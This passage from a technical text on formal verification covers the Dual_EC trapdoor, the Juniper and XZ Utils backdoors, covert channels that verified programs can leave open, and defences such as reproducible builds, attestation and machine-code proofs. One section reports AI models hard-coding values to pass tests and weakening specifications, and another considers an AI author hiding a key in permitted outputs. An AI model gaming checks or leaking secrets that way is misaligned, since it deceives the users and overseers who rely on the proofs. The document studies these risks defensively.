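As Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain, these constants can hide a trapdoor. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. Given one full output, they can find the point sQ by trying at most 65,536 values for the missing bits. They then multiply it by d:

*d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP*

The first coordinate of sP is the next state, so someone who knows d can predict everything that follows. Whoever picks the points can easily know d by choosing it first and calculating one point from the other. Anyone else who wants d has to solve the problem that nobody knows how to solve.

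Once the generator has its seed, the standard permits exactly one output, so a programmer who follows it has no freedom to abuse. Even a generator proved to conform to the standard would have been predictable to whoever held d. In the government-certified version of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, a bug made Dual_EC fail its self-test every time, so probably nobody used it. Trying to prove conformity would have exposed the bug, and fixing it would have made the trapdoor work.

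### From the first warnings to withdrawal

In June 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Dual_EC, supplied by the National Security Agency (NSA), as one of four approved generators. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST had asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. Anyone with that private key could calculate d. Johnson added that the NSA had rejected another way of generating Q and that he was not allowed to discuss that alternative publicly.

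NIST added an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but recommended against doing so. Products also had to use the supplied points to get government certification for Dual_EC. A company that generated its own points to remove the suspected trapdoor would therefore have failed certification.

In August 2007, Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson gave a short talk at a cryptography conference, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They publicly warned that the security of the Dual_EC generator depended on nobody knowing one number, and that its designer might know it. They said explicitly that they were not accusing NIST of planting a trapdoor, and suggested discarding more of each output and generating a new random Q for each use. That November, Bruce Schneier's Wired article *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* advised people not to use Dual_EC under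 any circumstances. NIST kept the generator, replying that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers.

In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Cryptographers had assumed that nobody used Dual_EC, but dozens of commercial libraries offered it, and it was the default in one from RSA Security. Reuters reported in December that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the default. NIST (2013) acknowledged that the standard had not described where its points came from, and recommended that people stop using Dual_EC. NIST (2014) then removed it from a draft revision of the standard. *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators* (Barker, Feldman and Witte, 2015) explains that the final version appeared without it in June 2015.

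The d for the standard points has never become public. To test whether the trapdoor would work in practice, Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and other researchers put their own points into four cryptographic libraries. They could then break encrypted web connections by observing them. On a 16-processor cluster, the attack took less than three seconds with the C version of RSA's library and about an hour with the Java version.

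### Juniper's routers

Juniper Networks sold routers that encrypt traffic between private networks. In 2008 it added Dual_EC to the routers' operating system, ScreenOS, with its own choice of Q. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed the later changes from dozens of ScreenOS versions. By late 2012 somebody had broken into the source code, replaced Q with a different point and changed the expected answer in the generator's self-test to match. Anyone who knew the new d then needed only a recording of the traffic to decrypt it. Juniper announced the discovery in December 2015. Nobody could have found the change by testing the output, which looked as random as before.

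Juniper said in 2013 that ScreenOS used Dual_EC only to supply seeds to a second generator, which would have hidden the output an attacker needs. The code appeared to do this. But the loop that ran the second generator shared its counter with the routine that supplied the seeds. That routine set the counter to 32, and the loop ran only while the counter was at most 31, so the second generator never ran. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS missed the mistake, as did several experienced researchers who suspected a bug in the seeding routine.

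Requiring a proof of conformity would have helped here, because nobody could have proved that the output came from the second generator. The requirement would have stopped the change to Q only if the specification contained the original Q and the intruder, who had edited the self-test, could not also edit the specification.

The 2008 version also lengthened the routers' nonces from 20 bytes to 32, both of which the protocol allowed. A nonce is a value used only once, and the routers sent theirs unencrypted when they set up a connection. An attacker needs about 26 bytes of Dual_EC output to recover its state, so only the 32-byte nonces were long enough.

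### Proving that a required output is safe

A better proof would show that the standard itself is secure. *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (Ye, Green and colleagues, 2017) does this for the main operations of another of NIST's four generators. It proves in Rocq that the C code in mbedTLS, a widely used library, follows the standard and that the standard's output is pseudorandom.

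They define a generator's output as "pseudorandom" if no adversary with a realistic amount of computing time can distinguish it from truly random bits noticeably better than by chance. With this proof, users don't have to trust NIST's design, but they do have to read the definition. Ye and colleagues report that one of them, Adam Petcher, had earlier tried to formalize a security proof for Dual_EC and ended up with an unprovable theorem, which revealed the weakness.

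The proof assumes that the generator starts from a perfectly random state and that its hash function, SHA-256, has properties that cryptographers generally accept but cannot prove. It does not cover how the generator gets its seed. Debian Linux once generated insecure random numbers for two years because somebody removed a line from the seeding code, and this proof would not have ruled out such an error.

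### A valid signature can reveal the key

A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key confirm that the holder of the matching private key approved a message. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, the signing program picks a secret random number for each signature, so one message has an enormous number of valid signatures. An obvious specification is:

*For every message m and every matching pair of keys, verify(public key, m, sign(private key, m)) = true.*

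This places no condition on the random number. An outsider who can predict the number used for even one signature can compute the private key with simple algebra. The author could also make the number depend on the private key, so that a series of signatures reveals the key to somebody who knows what to look for. In either case, every signature would still verify and the proof would still be valid.

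If a specification permits 2ᵏ different outputs for the same input, the choice among them can carry k bits of information. With 8 free bits per call, a 256-bit key takes

*256 ÷ 8 = 32 calls.*

With one free bit per signature, leaking 256 bits takes 256 signatures, which a busy server might make in a few seconds. If the author encrypts the leaked bits, they look like random noise to everyone else.

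Other choices can carry information in the same way. The protocol in Juniper's routers permits nonces of 8 to 256 bytes, which makes 249 possible lengths, so the length alone can carry almost 8 bits. The lengths of 33 nonces could convey a 256-bit key. Checkoway and colleagues know of no cryptographic reason for 256-byte nonces, and call the option an invitation to disclose sensitive data, "intentionally or not".

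### Other behaviour that specifications leave open

In *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, Jaeger and Hardin (2009) consider a malicious developer who looks for any weakness in a specification and delivers a trap along with a machine-checked proof of compliance. One such weakness is that a specification may not restrict what a program does when its preconditions aren't met. Their example is a program that stores numbers and returns the largest, with the precondition that the store contains at least one number. If someone asks for the largest number in an empty store, the specification permits any response, including a crash. Jaeger and Hardin's own version returns 0, but a hostile one could return something secret. To prevent this, either the program has to check the condition and respond in a specified way, or somebody has to prove that no caller ever breaks it.

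Specifications usually leave out running time and memory use too, because, as Jaeger and Hardin point out, proofs of conformity treat a program as a black box. A program whose running time depends on a secret key can reveal the key to anyone who can time it accurately, as in de Moura's example of the rewritten encryption library. Such an outlet is called a side channel when information escapes through it by accident, and a covert channel when someone uses it to send information. An author can also make a system fail when it is most needed by having the program use up memory or processor time.

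Some specifications also allow a program never to finish. The proofs about liblzma, for instance, constrain a function's result only if the function returns one. A program could meet such a specification and still stop responding to certain customers. It could also convey one bit of information by responding or not.

Finally, a program can affect parts of the computer that the machine model omits. The seL4 team describes a hypothetical version of its kernel for a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads or clears. One program could leave a message in them for the next program to read, and the proof might still hold.

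### Why refinement does not preserve secrecy

Refinement, the method behind the seL4 proof, shows that a program can do only what its specification permits. It preserves ordinary safety properties, such as "the program never writes outside its own memory", because such a property holds or fails for each run individually. If every permitted run has the property, so does every run of the program.

Secrecy is different because it depends on comparing runs. Suppose a program holds a secret bit, and its specification says that a certain operation may return either 0 or 1. The author writes a program that returns the secret bit:

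| Secret bit | Results the specification permits | Results the program can give |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The program refines the specification because the specification permits every result the program returns. The specification permits the same results for both secrets, so an observer relying on it can't rule out either one, but the program's result reveals the secret. The leak can't be attributed to any single run, since returning 0 is harmless if the program could also have returned 0 when the secret was 1.

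The usual formal version of secrecy is non-interference, which requires that what an observer can see not depend on the secret. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) cites an argument that a set of permitted runs cannot express this requirement. Expressing it takes a hyperproperty, which is a condition on the whole set of runs. Average response time is another hyperproperty.

Researchers have therefore developed stricter kinds of refinement. *The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2005) requires that someone watching a program learn no more about its hidden data than its specification allows. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to systems that run on several processor cores and deliberately release some information.

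In their main example, thread 1 may send messages to thread 2, but thread 2 may not send anything back. The specification silently discards a message if thread 2's queue is full. One implementation returns an error instead, which lets thread 2 signal to thread 1 by filling or emptying its queue. This implementation can still be proved correct by a standard refinement proof that compares only the queues' contents.

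The implementation also counts attempts to send messages. It raises the counter before checking whether the sender has permission, and lowers it if the sender does not. The final value is correct, but a thread on another core can see the temporary value and learn of the attempt. Sun and colleagues exclude such leaks by matching each step of the program with a step of the specification. A program step may change what a thread can see only if the matching specification step does too, and the security policy must treat both steps alike.

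Sun and colleagues applied the method to ARINC 653, a standard for operating systems that keep aircraft programs separate. The multicore version had two covert channels that researchers had already found in the single-core version. As with Dual_EC, the fault was in the standard, so a system could have conformed to it perfectly and still leaked information. Sun and colleagues proved that a revised version was secure, but their model did not include timing.

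### How the seL4 proof removed the choices

The seL4 team wanted to prove that the kernel can divide a computer into partitions that exchange information only where a policy allows. *seL4*, the 2013 paper on this proof, reports that working with the abstract specification took roughly a tenth of the effort that the C code would have taken. But the result applied to the C code only if refinement preserved it.

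The team therefore chose a security condition that rules out user-visible nondeterminism, in which the specification leaves open a choice whose outcome a program can see. The condition compares two states of the computer that look the same to some partition p and to the scheduler. If the running partition may send information to p, that partition's data must also be the same in both states. After the next step, the two states must still look the same to p. A specification that leaves a visible choice open fails this test, because the choice could go differently in the two states.

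The original specification left several such choices open, including which ready thread to run next, so a kernel that picked the thread according to a secret would have satisfied it. The team added a fully specified scheduler that gives each partition fixed turns, made other parts of the specification more exact, and then had to repair the existing proofs. They could leave open choices that no user program can see, such as some internal identification numbers. Of about 51 person-months of work, 23 went into removing nondeterminism and 26 into the information-flow proof.

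The proof also exposed leaks that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it is deleted, so when a partition deleted its own reference, the kernel's behaviour could reveal whether another partition still had one. The team avoided this by requiring an extra reference that no partition can delete. They also required device interrupts to be off, because the kernel did not keep one partition's interrupts separate from another's.

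The proof leaves out timing, so partitions may still leak information, for example through a shared processor cache or by calling the kernel just before a turn ends, which makes the turn overrun.

### What people and AI systems have been observed doing

None of the leaks described here came from an author who hid a secret in the permitted outputs of a verified program. The Juniper intruder acted deliberately, but ScreenOS had no machine-checked proof. The covert channels in ARINC 653 and seL4 were apparently accidental. The arithmetic shows that valid signatures can leak a key, but not how likely an AI model is to try it.

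AI models have produced programs that pass a check but miss its purpose. De Moura reports that a C compiler written by Claude agents contains values hard-coded only to satisfy its tests. A proof covering every input would rule this out, but a program can also meet a weak specification without doing what was intended, as some of the vericoding benchmark's successes did. These cases suggest that the model was trying to pass the verifier or had misunderstood the task, and they are not evidence that it was trying to harm the user. A user who wants to ignore the author's intentions still has to close the channels before anyone uses them.

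### Closing the channels

The simplest defence for signatures is to permit only one signature for each private key and message. Some schemes, such as Ed25519, calculate the secret number from the key and the message by a fixed formula, so the specification can require the signature that results. Outsiders can't confirm that a program uses the formula, because they would need the private key, but a proof about the code can show that it does.

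This defence would not have made Dual_EC safe, because Dual_EC already permitted only one output. Users also need evidence that the required output is safe. A program that creates new keys needs real randomness. Its specification can treat the random bytes as an input and fix the output for each input, but the bytes must then come from a source the program's author doesn't control. For other programs, permitting only one output may be too restrictive. If a compressor had to produce one particular file for each input, nobody could improve its compression without changing the specification.

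Proofs of non-interference allow more freedom, but strict non-interference would reject every signing program, because a signature must depend on the private key. A practical policy lists what the program may release and forbids everything else. The program could still hide extra information in the signature, so the signature needs an exact specification.

A constant-time proof applies non-interference to timing. It typically shows that two runs with the same public inputs but different secrets take the same branches and use the same memory addresses. The guarantee depends on the machine model, since on some processors the same instruction can take longer for some values than for others. It also has to hold for the binary, because a compiler can add branches to branch-free code, and even CompCert's theorem does not rule this out. Ye and colleagues did not address side channels in their proof,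 but they mention a method that checks for leaks in one of CompCert's last intermediate languages, close to the machine code.

Limits on time and memory prevent a program from hanging or exhausting the computer. For seL4, Klein and colleagues describe a separate analysis of the binary that calculates the longest time a kernel operation can take. A maximum is weak protection against leaks because a program can still reveal information by varying its running time below that limit. Making every response take the full time would remove that signal but slow the program down.

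Restricting a program's inputs and outputs helps even when nobody has found all the choices its specification leaves open. lean-zip's proven compression function receives only the data and a compression level. DEFLATE lets it encode the same data in many ways, but the function isn't given a key that it could hide in its choice of encoding. A signing program must have the key, but it doesn't need access to the network or the clock, and another program can limit what it sends out.

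Checkoway and colleagues recommend similar precautions for random numbers. Programs could use separate generators for public nonces and secret keys, or scramble a generator's output with a hash function before revealing any of it. Protocols could also make nonces no longer than necessary. Checkoway and colleagues acknowledge that shorter nonces cannot stop every leak, but think they may make the attack more complicated and the code it needs harder to hide.

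## The XZ Utils backdoor and binding a proof to the deployed program

Even a perfect proof protects users only if they run the program it is about. Binding is the evidence that they do. In 2024, an attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools for Linux, showed how easily a running program can differ from its published source code. The source was in a public repository, but the official release contained an altered build script that put a backdoor into the library liblzma. Two years later, AI agents verified parts of the same library.

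### How the release differed from the repository

Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) traces the attack to 2021, when somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing improvements. Another account complained about slow releases, and Tan became a co-maintainer. On 23 February 2024, Tan added two compressed files to the repository's test folder. They contained the disguised backdoor, but nothing in the repository used them.

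The next day Tan published version 5.6.0. GitHub, which hosted the project, generates an archive of the repository for every release. Developers of C programs often also upload their own archive, with build files prepared in advance, and many Linux packages are built from the uploaded archive. Tan's archive included a build script, build-to-host.m4, with a malicious line that was not in the repository.

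Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, explained that the line extracted a second script from one test file during the build. That script unpacked compiled code from the other test file, and the linker joined the code to liblzma. This happened only in Debian or RPM package builds, so a developer who compiled the archive by hand got a clean library.

The backdoor targeted sshd, which lets administrators log in to servers remotely. The program doesn't use liblzma itself, but several distributions had modified it to load a system library that does. Once in memory, the backdoor replaced the address of a function that sshd uses to check login keys. Whoever held a particular private key could then run any command on the server without logging in. Freund investigated because failed logins were taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Few distributions had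 adopted the release by then, although nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

A proof that every C function in the repository was correct could have been valid, because the backdoor was not in the C code. It would have shown that liblzma decompresses files correctly, which the backdoored copies presumably did too. A proof about sshd's source code would have been just as valid, and it would not have ruled out the backdoor either. Even CompCert's guarantee would not have covered the malicious code, because that code was already compiled when the linker added it.

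The archive also had a valid signature. Liguori (2024) pointed out in the discussion after Freund's message that the attacker clearly had access to the signing key.

### Thompson's compiler

Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed Tan's build script, but Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described an attack in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that leaves no trace in any source file. He altered a C compiler to insert a backdoor when it compiled the login program, and to insert the code for both alterations when it compiled the C compiler. After that he no longer needed the altered source, because anyone who compiled the compiler's clean source with the altered binary got another altered binary.

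*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) recounts that Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described such an attack in 1974 after examining the operating system Multics. Thompson actually carried one out, according to *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes on the lecture. A colleague noticed because a bug made the compiler's binary one byte longer each time it compiled itself.

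Thompson opened his lecture by suggesting that "perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software" than a statement that the software is safe. This is the opposite of the argument for ignoring the author, and a proof about source code does not refute it. A proof about the binary does protect against the attack on the compiler, since it holds whichever compiler produced the bytes. But in a passage that Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes, he added that he could have targeted an assembler, a loader or processor microcode instead. A proof about a binary still depends on the loader and the microcode.

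### From the theorem to the running program

An attacker can substitute something at any of these links:

| Link | Possible substitution | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Source version | Another version, or an archive with extra files | A hash of the exact files in the theorem |
| Compiler | One that inserts code | A verified compiler, a second compiler, or a proof about the binary |
| Build | A script or server that adds code | An independent rebuild, or a record signed by hardware |
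| Package | A different binary after the build | The binary's hash in the build record |
| Signature | Anything the key's holder, or a thief, has signed | A public log, together with the binary's hash |
| Loader | Other bytes, or an extra library | A trusted loader that checks everything it loads |
| Configuration | Settings that disable a check | A theorem that covers the settings, and a record of them |
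| Processor | A faulty or altered chip | Tests against the machine model |

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. With a good hash function, nobody can find two files that have the same one.

### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and settings always produce the same bytes. Other people can then repeat the build and compare hashes. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) proposes independent monitors that rebuild every package a distribution changes and raise an alarm if a hash differs.

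This would expose code added on a build server. Attackers added code this way in 2020 at SolarWinds, whose network-management software many businesses and government bodies used. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the source repository never changed, so only a forensic inspection of the build machines revealed the attack.

Making a build reproducible takes work, because compilers and packaging tools tend to record times, folder names and the order in which they happened to process files. Debian took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image. The share of its packages that were unreproducible fell from 6.1 percent in the 2017 release to 2.0 percent in the 2023 release.

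A matching rebuild shows that the binary came from the stated inputs. Users still have to trust those inputs and at least one of the people rebuilding the binary. Rebuilding XZ Utils from Tan's archive would have reproduced the backdoor. Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on, and found only 10 that used the archive generated from the repository. Rebuilding also doesn't stop Thompson's attack if everybody uses the same altered compiler.

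Restricting which files a build may read can catch an attack that rebuilding misses. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes Foreman, a tool that checks which files each stage of a build opens. Its developers wrote a rule that compiling XZ Utils must not involve the test files. When they built the compromised release, Foreman warned about exactly the two files that contained the backdoor. The developers knew what to look for when they wrote the rule, but it would suit most projects.

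### Compiling a compiler by two routes

Wheeler's method uses a second compiler to detect Thompson's attack. Suppose a user has a compiler binary A, supposedly built by compiling the source code s with an earlier copy of itself. The user also has an unrelated compiler, T.

1. Compile s with T. The result, B₁, contains different machine code from A, because T generates code differently, but it should behave as s specifies.
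2. Compile s with B₁ to get B₂.
3. Compare B₂ with A.

If A has not been tampered with, A and B₂ both come from compiling s with a compiler that behaves as s specifies, so they should be identical. If A contains Thompson's additions, B₂ lacks them, so the two differ.

This works only if the compiler is reproducible and T compiles s correctly. T may have other bugs, or backdoors that affect other programs. An attacker could escape detection only by also corrupting T so that it inserted the same code into the same compiler. Wheeler proved formally that the method works under these assumptions. He tried it on four compilers, including GCC and a small Lisp compiler that contained a deliberate attack of this kind.

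A match shows only that the binary corresponds to its source. Somebody still has to read that source or prove it correct.

### CakeML's compiler

CakeML is a compiler for a dialect of ML that provides both the proof and the link to the binary. Its developers wrote it in the proof assistant HOL4 and proved, for every program P that it compiles:

*The machine code compile(P) behaves as P does, except that it may run out of memory and stop.*

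CompCert has a similar theorem, but its users need an ordinary compiler to turn CompCert itself into a binary. CakeML's developers avoided that by running their compiler inside the logic. Since "compile" is a mathematical function, HOL4 can work out its value one step at a time, much as it would work out 2 + 2. They did this with the compiler's own source code as P, which gave them another theorem:

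*compile(the compiler's source code) = these bytes.*

Together, the two theorems imply that the bytes are a correct compiler. No existing compiler translated the source into those bytes, so an altered compiler could not have added anything to them. But ordinary compilers produced the software HOL4 runs on, and an attacker could in principle have used one of them to make HOL4 accept a false theorem. That attack would have to recognize and subvert a proof checker, and rechecking the proof on a different system could expose it. Users must also trust some unproven C code that CakeML programs use for input and output.

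### Signed build records and public logs

Most people who install software never rebuild it, but they can look at records of how it was built. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes the main systems for making and signing these records. With in-toto, the people or machines responsible for each step of producing a program sign a statement about that step. SLSA is a standard whose build records use in-toto's format to identify a program, the system that built it, the build settings and the dependencies. Sigstore makes signing easier by tying short-lived keys to accounts that people already have, and records the signatures in a public log.

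Each new entry in such a log changes a hash that covers all the entries, so the log's operator can't secretly alter or delete an old one. Developers can watch the log for signatures they didn't make, which would reveal a stolen key. The log would not have stopped Tan, who was an official maintainer.

A signed record proves that the signer made a claim, but the claim may be false or incomplete. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) points out that SLSA doesn't require a complete list of dependencies. In-toto's rules let unlisted files through unless the last rule forbids them, so an extra file like Tan's build script could get in. Even a true and complete record describes only where a program came from. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating it as proof that the program meets its requirements.

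### Attestation by hardware

Some processors can vouch for a build themselves. They run a virtual machine in protected memory, which the computer's operator cannot read or change through software. The processor calculates a hash of what the machine loads at start-up and signs it with a key that the manufacturer can vouch for. This is called remote attestation. Hugenroth and colleagues use it as follows:

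1. The protected machine starts from a publicly available system image.
2. It downloads the source code and records its hash before running any of the project's build scripts.
3. It runs the build in a sandbox, so that the scripts cannot change the recorded hash.
4. It calculates the binary's hash, and the hardware signs the hashes of the image, the source and the binary together.

Users check the signature instead of repeating the build, so the build doesn't have to be reproducible. Hugenroth and colleagues built large programs such as the Clang compiler without modifying them. Starting the protected machine took 42 seconds, and the builds took about 14 percent longer than usual.

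Users have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and know which image hash to expect. The FOSDEM talk *Reproducible builds for confidential computing* calls attestation "worthless" without reproducible builds in its title, because a user otherwise has to take the expected hash from somebody else. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a build system that solves this with a reproducible image. Anyone can rebuild the image and confirm its hash, even if the programs built with it are not reproducible.

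People with physical access to the machine are a greater danger. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracts signing keys from current hardware with equipment costing less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can forge attestations. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running the same reproducible build on hardware from several manufacturers, which protects users as long as one manufacturer is trustworthy.

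They also believe that attestable builds would have prevented the SolarWinds and XZ attacks or made them much harder. This is convincing for SolarWinds. For XZ Utils, the claim holds only if the build uses the repository's source, since an attestable build of Tan's archive would have produced a genuine certificate for a backdoored library.

Ron and Monperrus (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, use cryptography instead of special hardware. They ran a small C compiler on a simulated processor that produces a proof of everything it computed. Anyone can use the proof to confirm that this compiler turned this source into this assembly code, without trusting the machine that ran it. For random test programs, the median compilation took 79 seconds instead of 0.009, and checking the proof took 50 seconds. Anyone who has the source and the compiler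 could recompile the program thousands of times faster than they could check the proof.

Checking time grew only slightly with program size, so the method may eventually make sense for builds that take hours. But the proof shows only which compiler ran, so a build made with Thompson's backdoored compiler would also have had a valid proof.

### A theorem about five bytes

If the theorem is about the binary, as it is for xv6, users don't need to know how anyone produced it. They need to know only that the bytes they run are the bytes in the theorem. On a 64-bit x86 processor, a function that adds one to a number can consist of five bytes:

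*48 8D 47 01 C3*

The first four bytes add one to the input, and the last returns to the caller. An untrusted author sends the bytes with a proof of this theorem:

*If these five bytes are in memory at address p, and the processor starts at p with x in register rdi, then it returns with x + 1 in register rax.*

(The sum wraps around to 0 if x is the largest possible number.) The user's proof checker accepts the proof. A small program then copies the five bytes out of the theorem and records their hash. It doesn't use a separate file from the author, because that file might contain different bytes.

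Whenever somebody starts the function, the loader reads its file into memory, calculates the hash and compares it with the recorded hash. If an attacker has changed 01 to 02, so that the function adds two, the hashes differ and the loader refuses to run it. The loader must calculate the hash from the copy in memory that it is about to run. If it checked the file on disk and then read the file again, an attacker could replace it in between.

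The compiler, the build server, the package and its signature are no longer in the trusted base. The user still has to trust the checker, the program that records the hash, the hash function, the loader, and the machine model. Somebody also has to protect the record of hashes, because an attacker who can add a hash to it can run any program.

### What the hash does not cover

The XZ backdoor didn't alter sshd's own file, so a loader that checked only that file would have missed the backdoor. The loader has to check every library that shares the program's memory. Linux can record the hash of each file it opens, and an administrator can compare those hashes with a list of permitted ones. The hashes identify the libraries, but only a proof or an inspection can show that a library doesn't tamper with the rest of the program.

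Loaders also change programs as they load them. They fill in the addresses of the library functions a program calls, so some of the bytes in memory differ from those in the file. The backdoor overwrote one of these addresses. A theorem about such a program has to state which function each address must point to, and some mechanism has to enforce that.

Settings can change what a program does without changing its bytes. Freund found that the backdoor became active only if one environment variable was set and several others were not. Arko and Asad's build system includes the operating system's start-up options in the signed measurement, because an option can turn off a security feature.

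An updated program has a new hash, so the loader will reject even an urgent security fix until somebody has proved it correct. An administrator who can override the loader in an emergency can also be tricked into doing so. The old version's proof stays valid even if its specification turns out to be wrong, so an attacker can reinstall that version unless somebody removes its hash from the record.

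### Amazon's s2n-bignum

Amazon uses theorems about exact bytes of machine code for its cryptographic library, AWS-LC. The library's routines for arithmetic on very large numbers come from s2n-bignum, a collection of hand-written assembly code with proofs in HOL Light. Amazon Web Services (2024) described the theorem for two of them as covering "their specific sequence of object code bytes". Each routine's theorem specifies its bytes, the conditions under which a program may call it, its result, and everything it may change. The build compares those bytes with the assembler's output, so nobody has to trust the assembler.

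The s2n-bignum documentation lists the remaining assumptions in detail. One is that when projects copy the assembly code and assemble it on their own systems, the resulting bytes match those in the proofs. These projects have no systematic check for this. Running the proofs again would reveal a difference, but may take too long for routine builds. The documentation mentions comparing hashes, the method in the five-byte example, as one missing check.

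The code that calls a routine also has to meet its conditions. Some routines give the right answer only if the input and output don't overlap in memory. Amazon has separate proofs for parts of AWS-LC. In a 2024 copy of its documentation, AWS warns that the elliptic-curve proof and the s2n-bignum proofs use different specifications of the arithmetic, which makes the combined guarantee conditional.

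The developers wrote the machine model by hand from the manufacturers' manuals. In every round of automatic testing, they run random instructions for 30 minutes on eight processor cores and compare the results with the model's. Since late 2025, they have added constant-time proofs for every routine AWS-LC uses.

HOL Light runs on the programming language OCaml, and a bug in OCaml could let someone construct a false theorem. The documentation treats this as a small risk because it assumes the people writing the proofs are not hostile. Amazon can reasonably assume that about its own engineers, but proofs from an unknown AI agent would need a further check. One existing tool records each step of a HOL Light proof so that a separate program can check it. Another option is Candle, the version of HOL Light that has been verified down to machine code with the help of CakeML.

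### Attaching a proof to a build record

Imamura's proposal, published in October 2026, would attach a proof checker's verdict to the record of a build. Protected hardware signs two certificates:

*Build certificate: hash of the source, hash of the build settings, hash of the binary*

*Audit certificate: hash of the source, hash of the build settings, what the auditor checked, verdict*

The auditor can be any automatic tool, including a proof checker, in which case the certificate contains the specification. A user confirms that both certificates are for the same source and settings, and that the binary's hash matches the running program's. The source and the proof can remain secret, so a company could show its customers that the program has a valid proof without letting them see the code. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) describes a similar system for certifying properties of confidential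 software, data and AI models.

Imamura's prototype produces audit certificates but does not yet run a proof checker. Its auditor is Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for common security mistakes. Imamura also warns that developers could run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so users should decide beforehand which specification they require.

Even if the auditor were a proof checker, a proof about source code would still require trusting the compiler, because the build certificate identifies the compiler but doesn't show that it translated the program correctly. Imamura's design also allows the auditor to examine a binary directly, without a build certificate. If the checker verified a theorem about the machine code, the audit certificate would contain the hash of the bytes the theorem covers, and a loader could compare it with the hash of the program it was about to run.

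## Machine-code proofs by Claude for 123 open-source libraries

A loader can confirm that it is running the exact bytes a theorem covers, but for most software nobody has proved such a theorem. xv6 is a teaching system, and Amazon's proofs cover hand-written arithmetic routines. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that uses AI for formal verification, published proofs about ordinary libraries that other people had written without verification in mind. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Nickolai Zeldovich, one of the two researchers who produced the xv6 proof, is a co-author.

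They argue that AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the usual defences are no longer enough. Reading the code more carefully would not help much either. Jason Gross, Theorem's co-founder and a co-author, told VentureBeat that he wouldn't know how to review 60,000 lines of code if somebody asked him to.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

All 123 libraries are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each library comes with fuzz tests, which are short pieces of code that receive bytes and pass them to part of the library. A test for a picture library might treat the bytes as a picture file, open it and release the memory. The fuzzer runs the test repeatedly with different bytes and reports any input that makes it fail.

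Such a test is already most of a specification. Its author has chosen which functions to call, in what order and with what settings. The fuzzer tries only some inputs, but a theorem can cover them all. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a property that amounts to this:

*For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.*

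An assertion is a condition in the code that the program checks as it runs. Claude proved the property for 239 tests, or entry points. The number of possible inputs smaller than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try a noticeable fraction of them.

The method has five steps:

1. Software converts the fuzz test into a formal statement like the one above.
2. An ordinary compiler turns the test and the library into a program for RISC-V, the processor design used in the xv6 proof.
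3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq about the program's machine code.
4. If Claude gets stuck, it works out whether the proof lacks an argument or the library has a bug. If there is a bug, Claude patches the library and resumes the proof.
5. Rocq's proof checker accepts or rejects the finished proof.

As with xv6, nobody has to trust the compiler, because the theorem is about the compiler's output.

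Using existing tests also avoids some of the problems with AI-written specifications. People wrote these tests earlier and for another purpose, so the specification and the proof have largely independent origins, as De Millo and colleagues wanted. If an agent weakened a test to make its proof easier, anyone could find the change by comparing the test with the original.

The theorem guarantees only what the test checks. If a test rejected every input before calling the library, its theorem would be true and easy to prove, but useless. Some tests check for more than crashes. If a compression library's test asserts that decompressing the compressed data returns the original, the theorem guarantees that too, because a failed assertion counts as a failure.

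### When a proof gets stuck

Suppose a library reads pictures in a simple format. A file begins with the picture's width w and height h, each a 32-bit number, followed by one byte for each pixel. The library does the following:

1. n := w × h, as a 32-bit number
2. if the number of bytes left in the file is not n, reject the file
3. reserve n bytes of memory
4. copy h rows of w bytes each into that memory

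Claude has to prove that no row goes past the end of the reserved memory. If the rows are numbered from 0, this means that for every row r below h:

*(r + 1) × w ≤ n*

This follows immediately if n is the true product of w and h, but a product of 2³² or more wraps around. Claude therefore also has to show that w × h is less than 2³², which these four lines don't guarantee.

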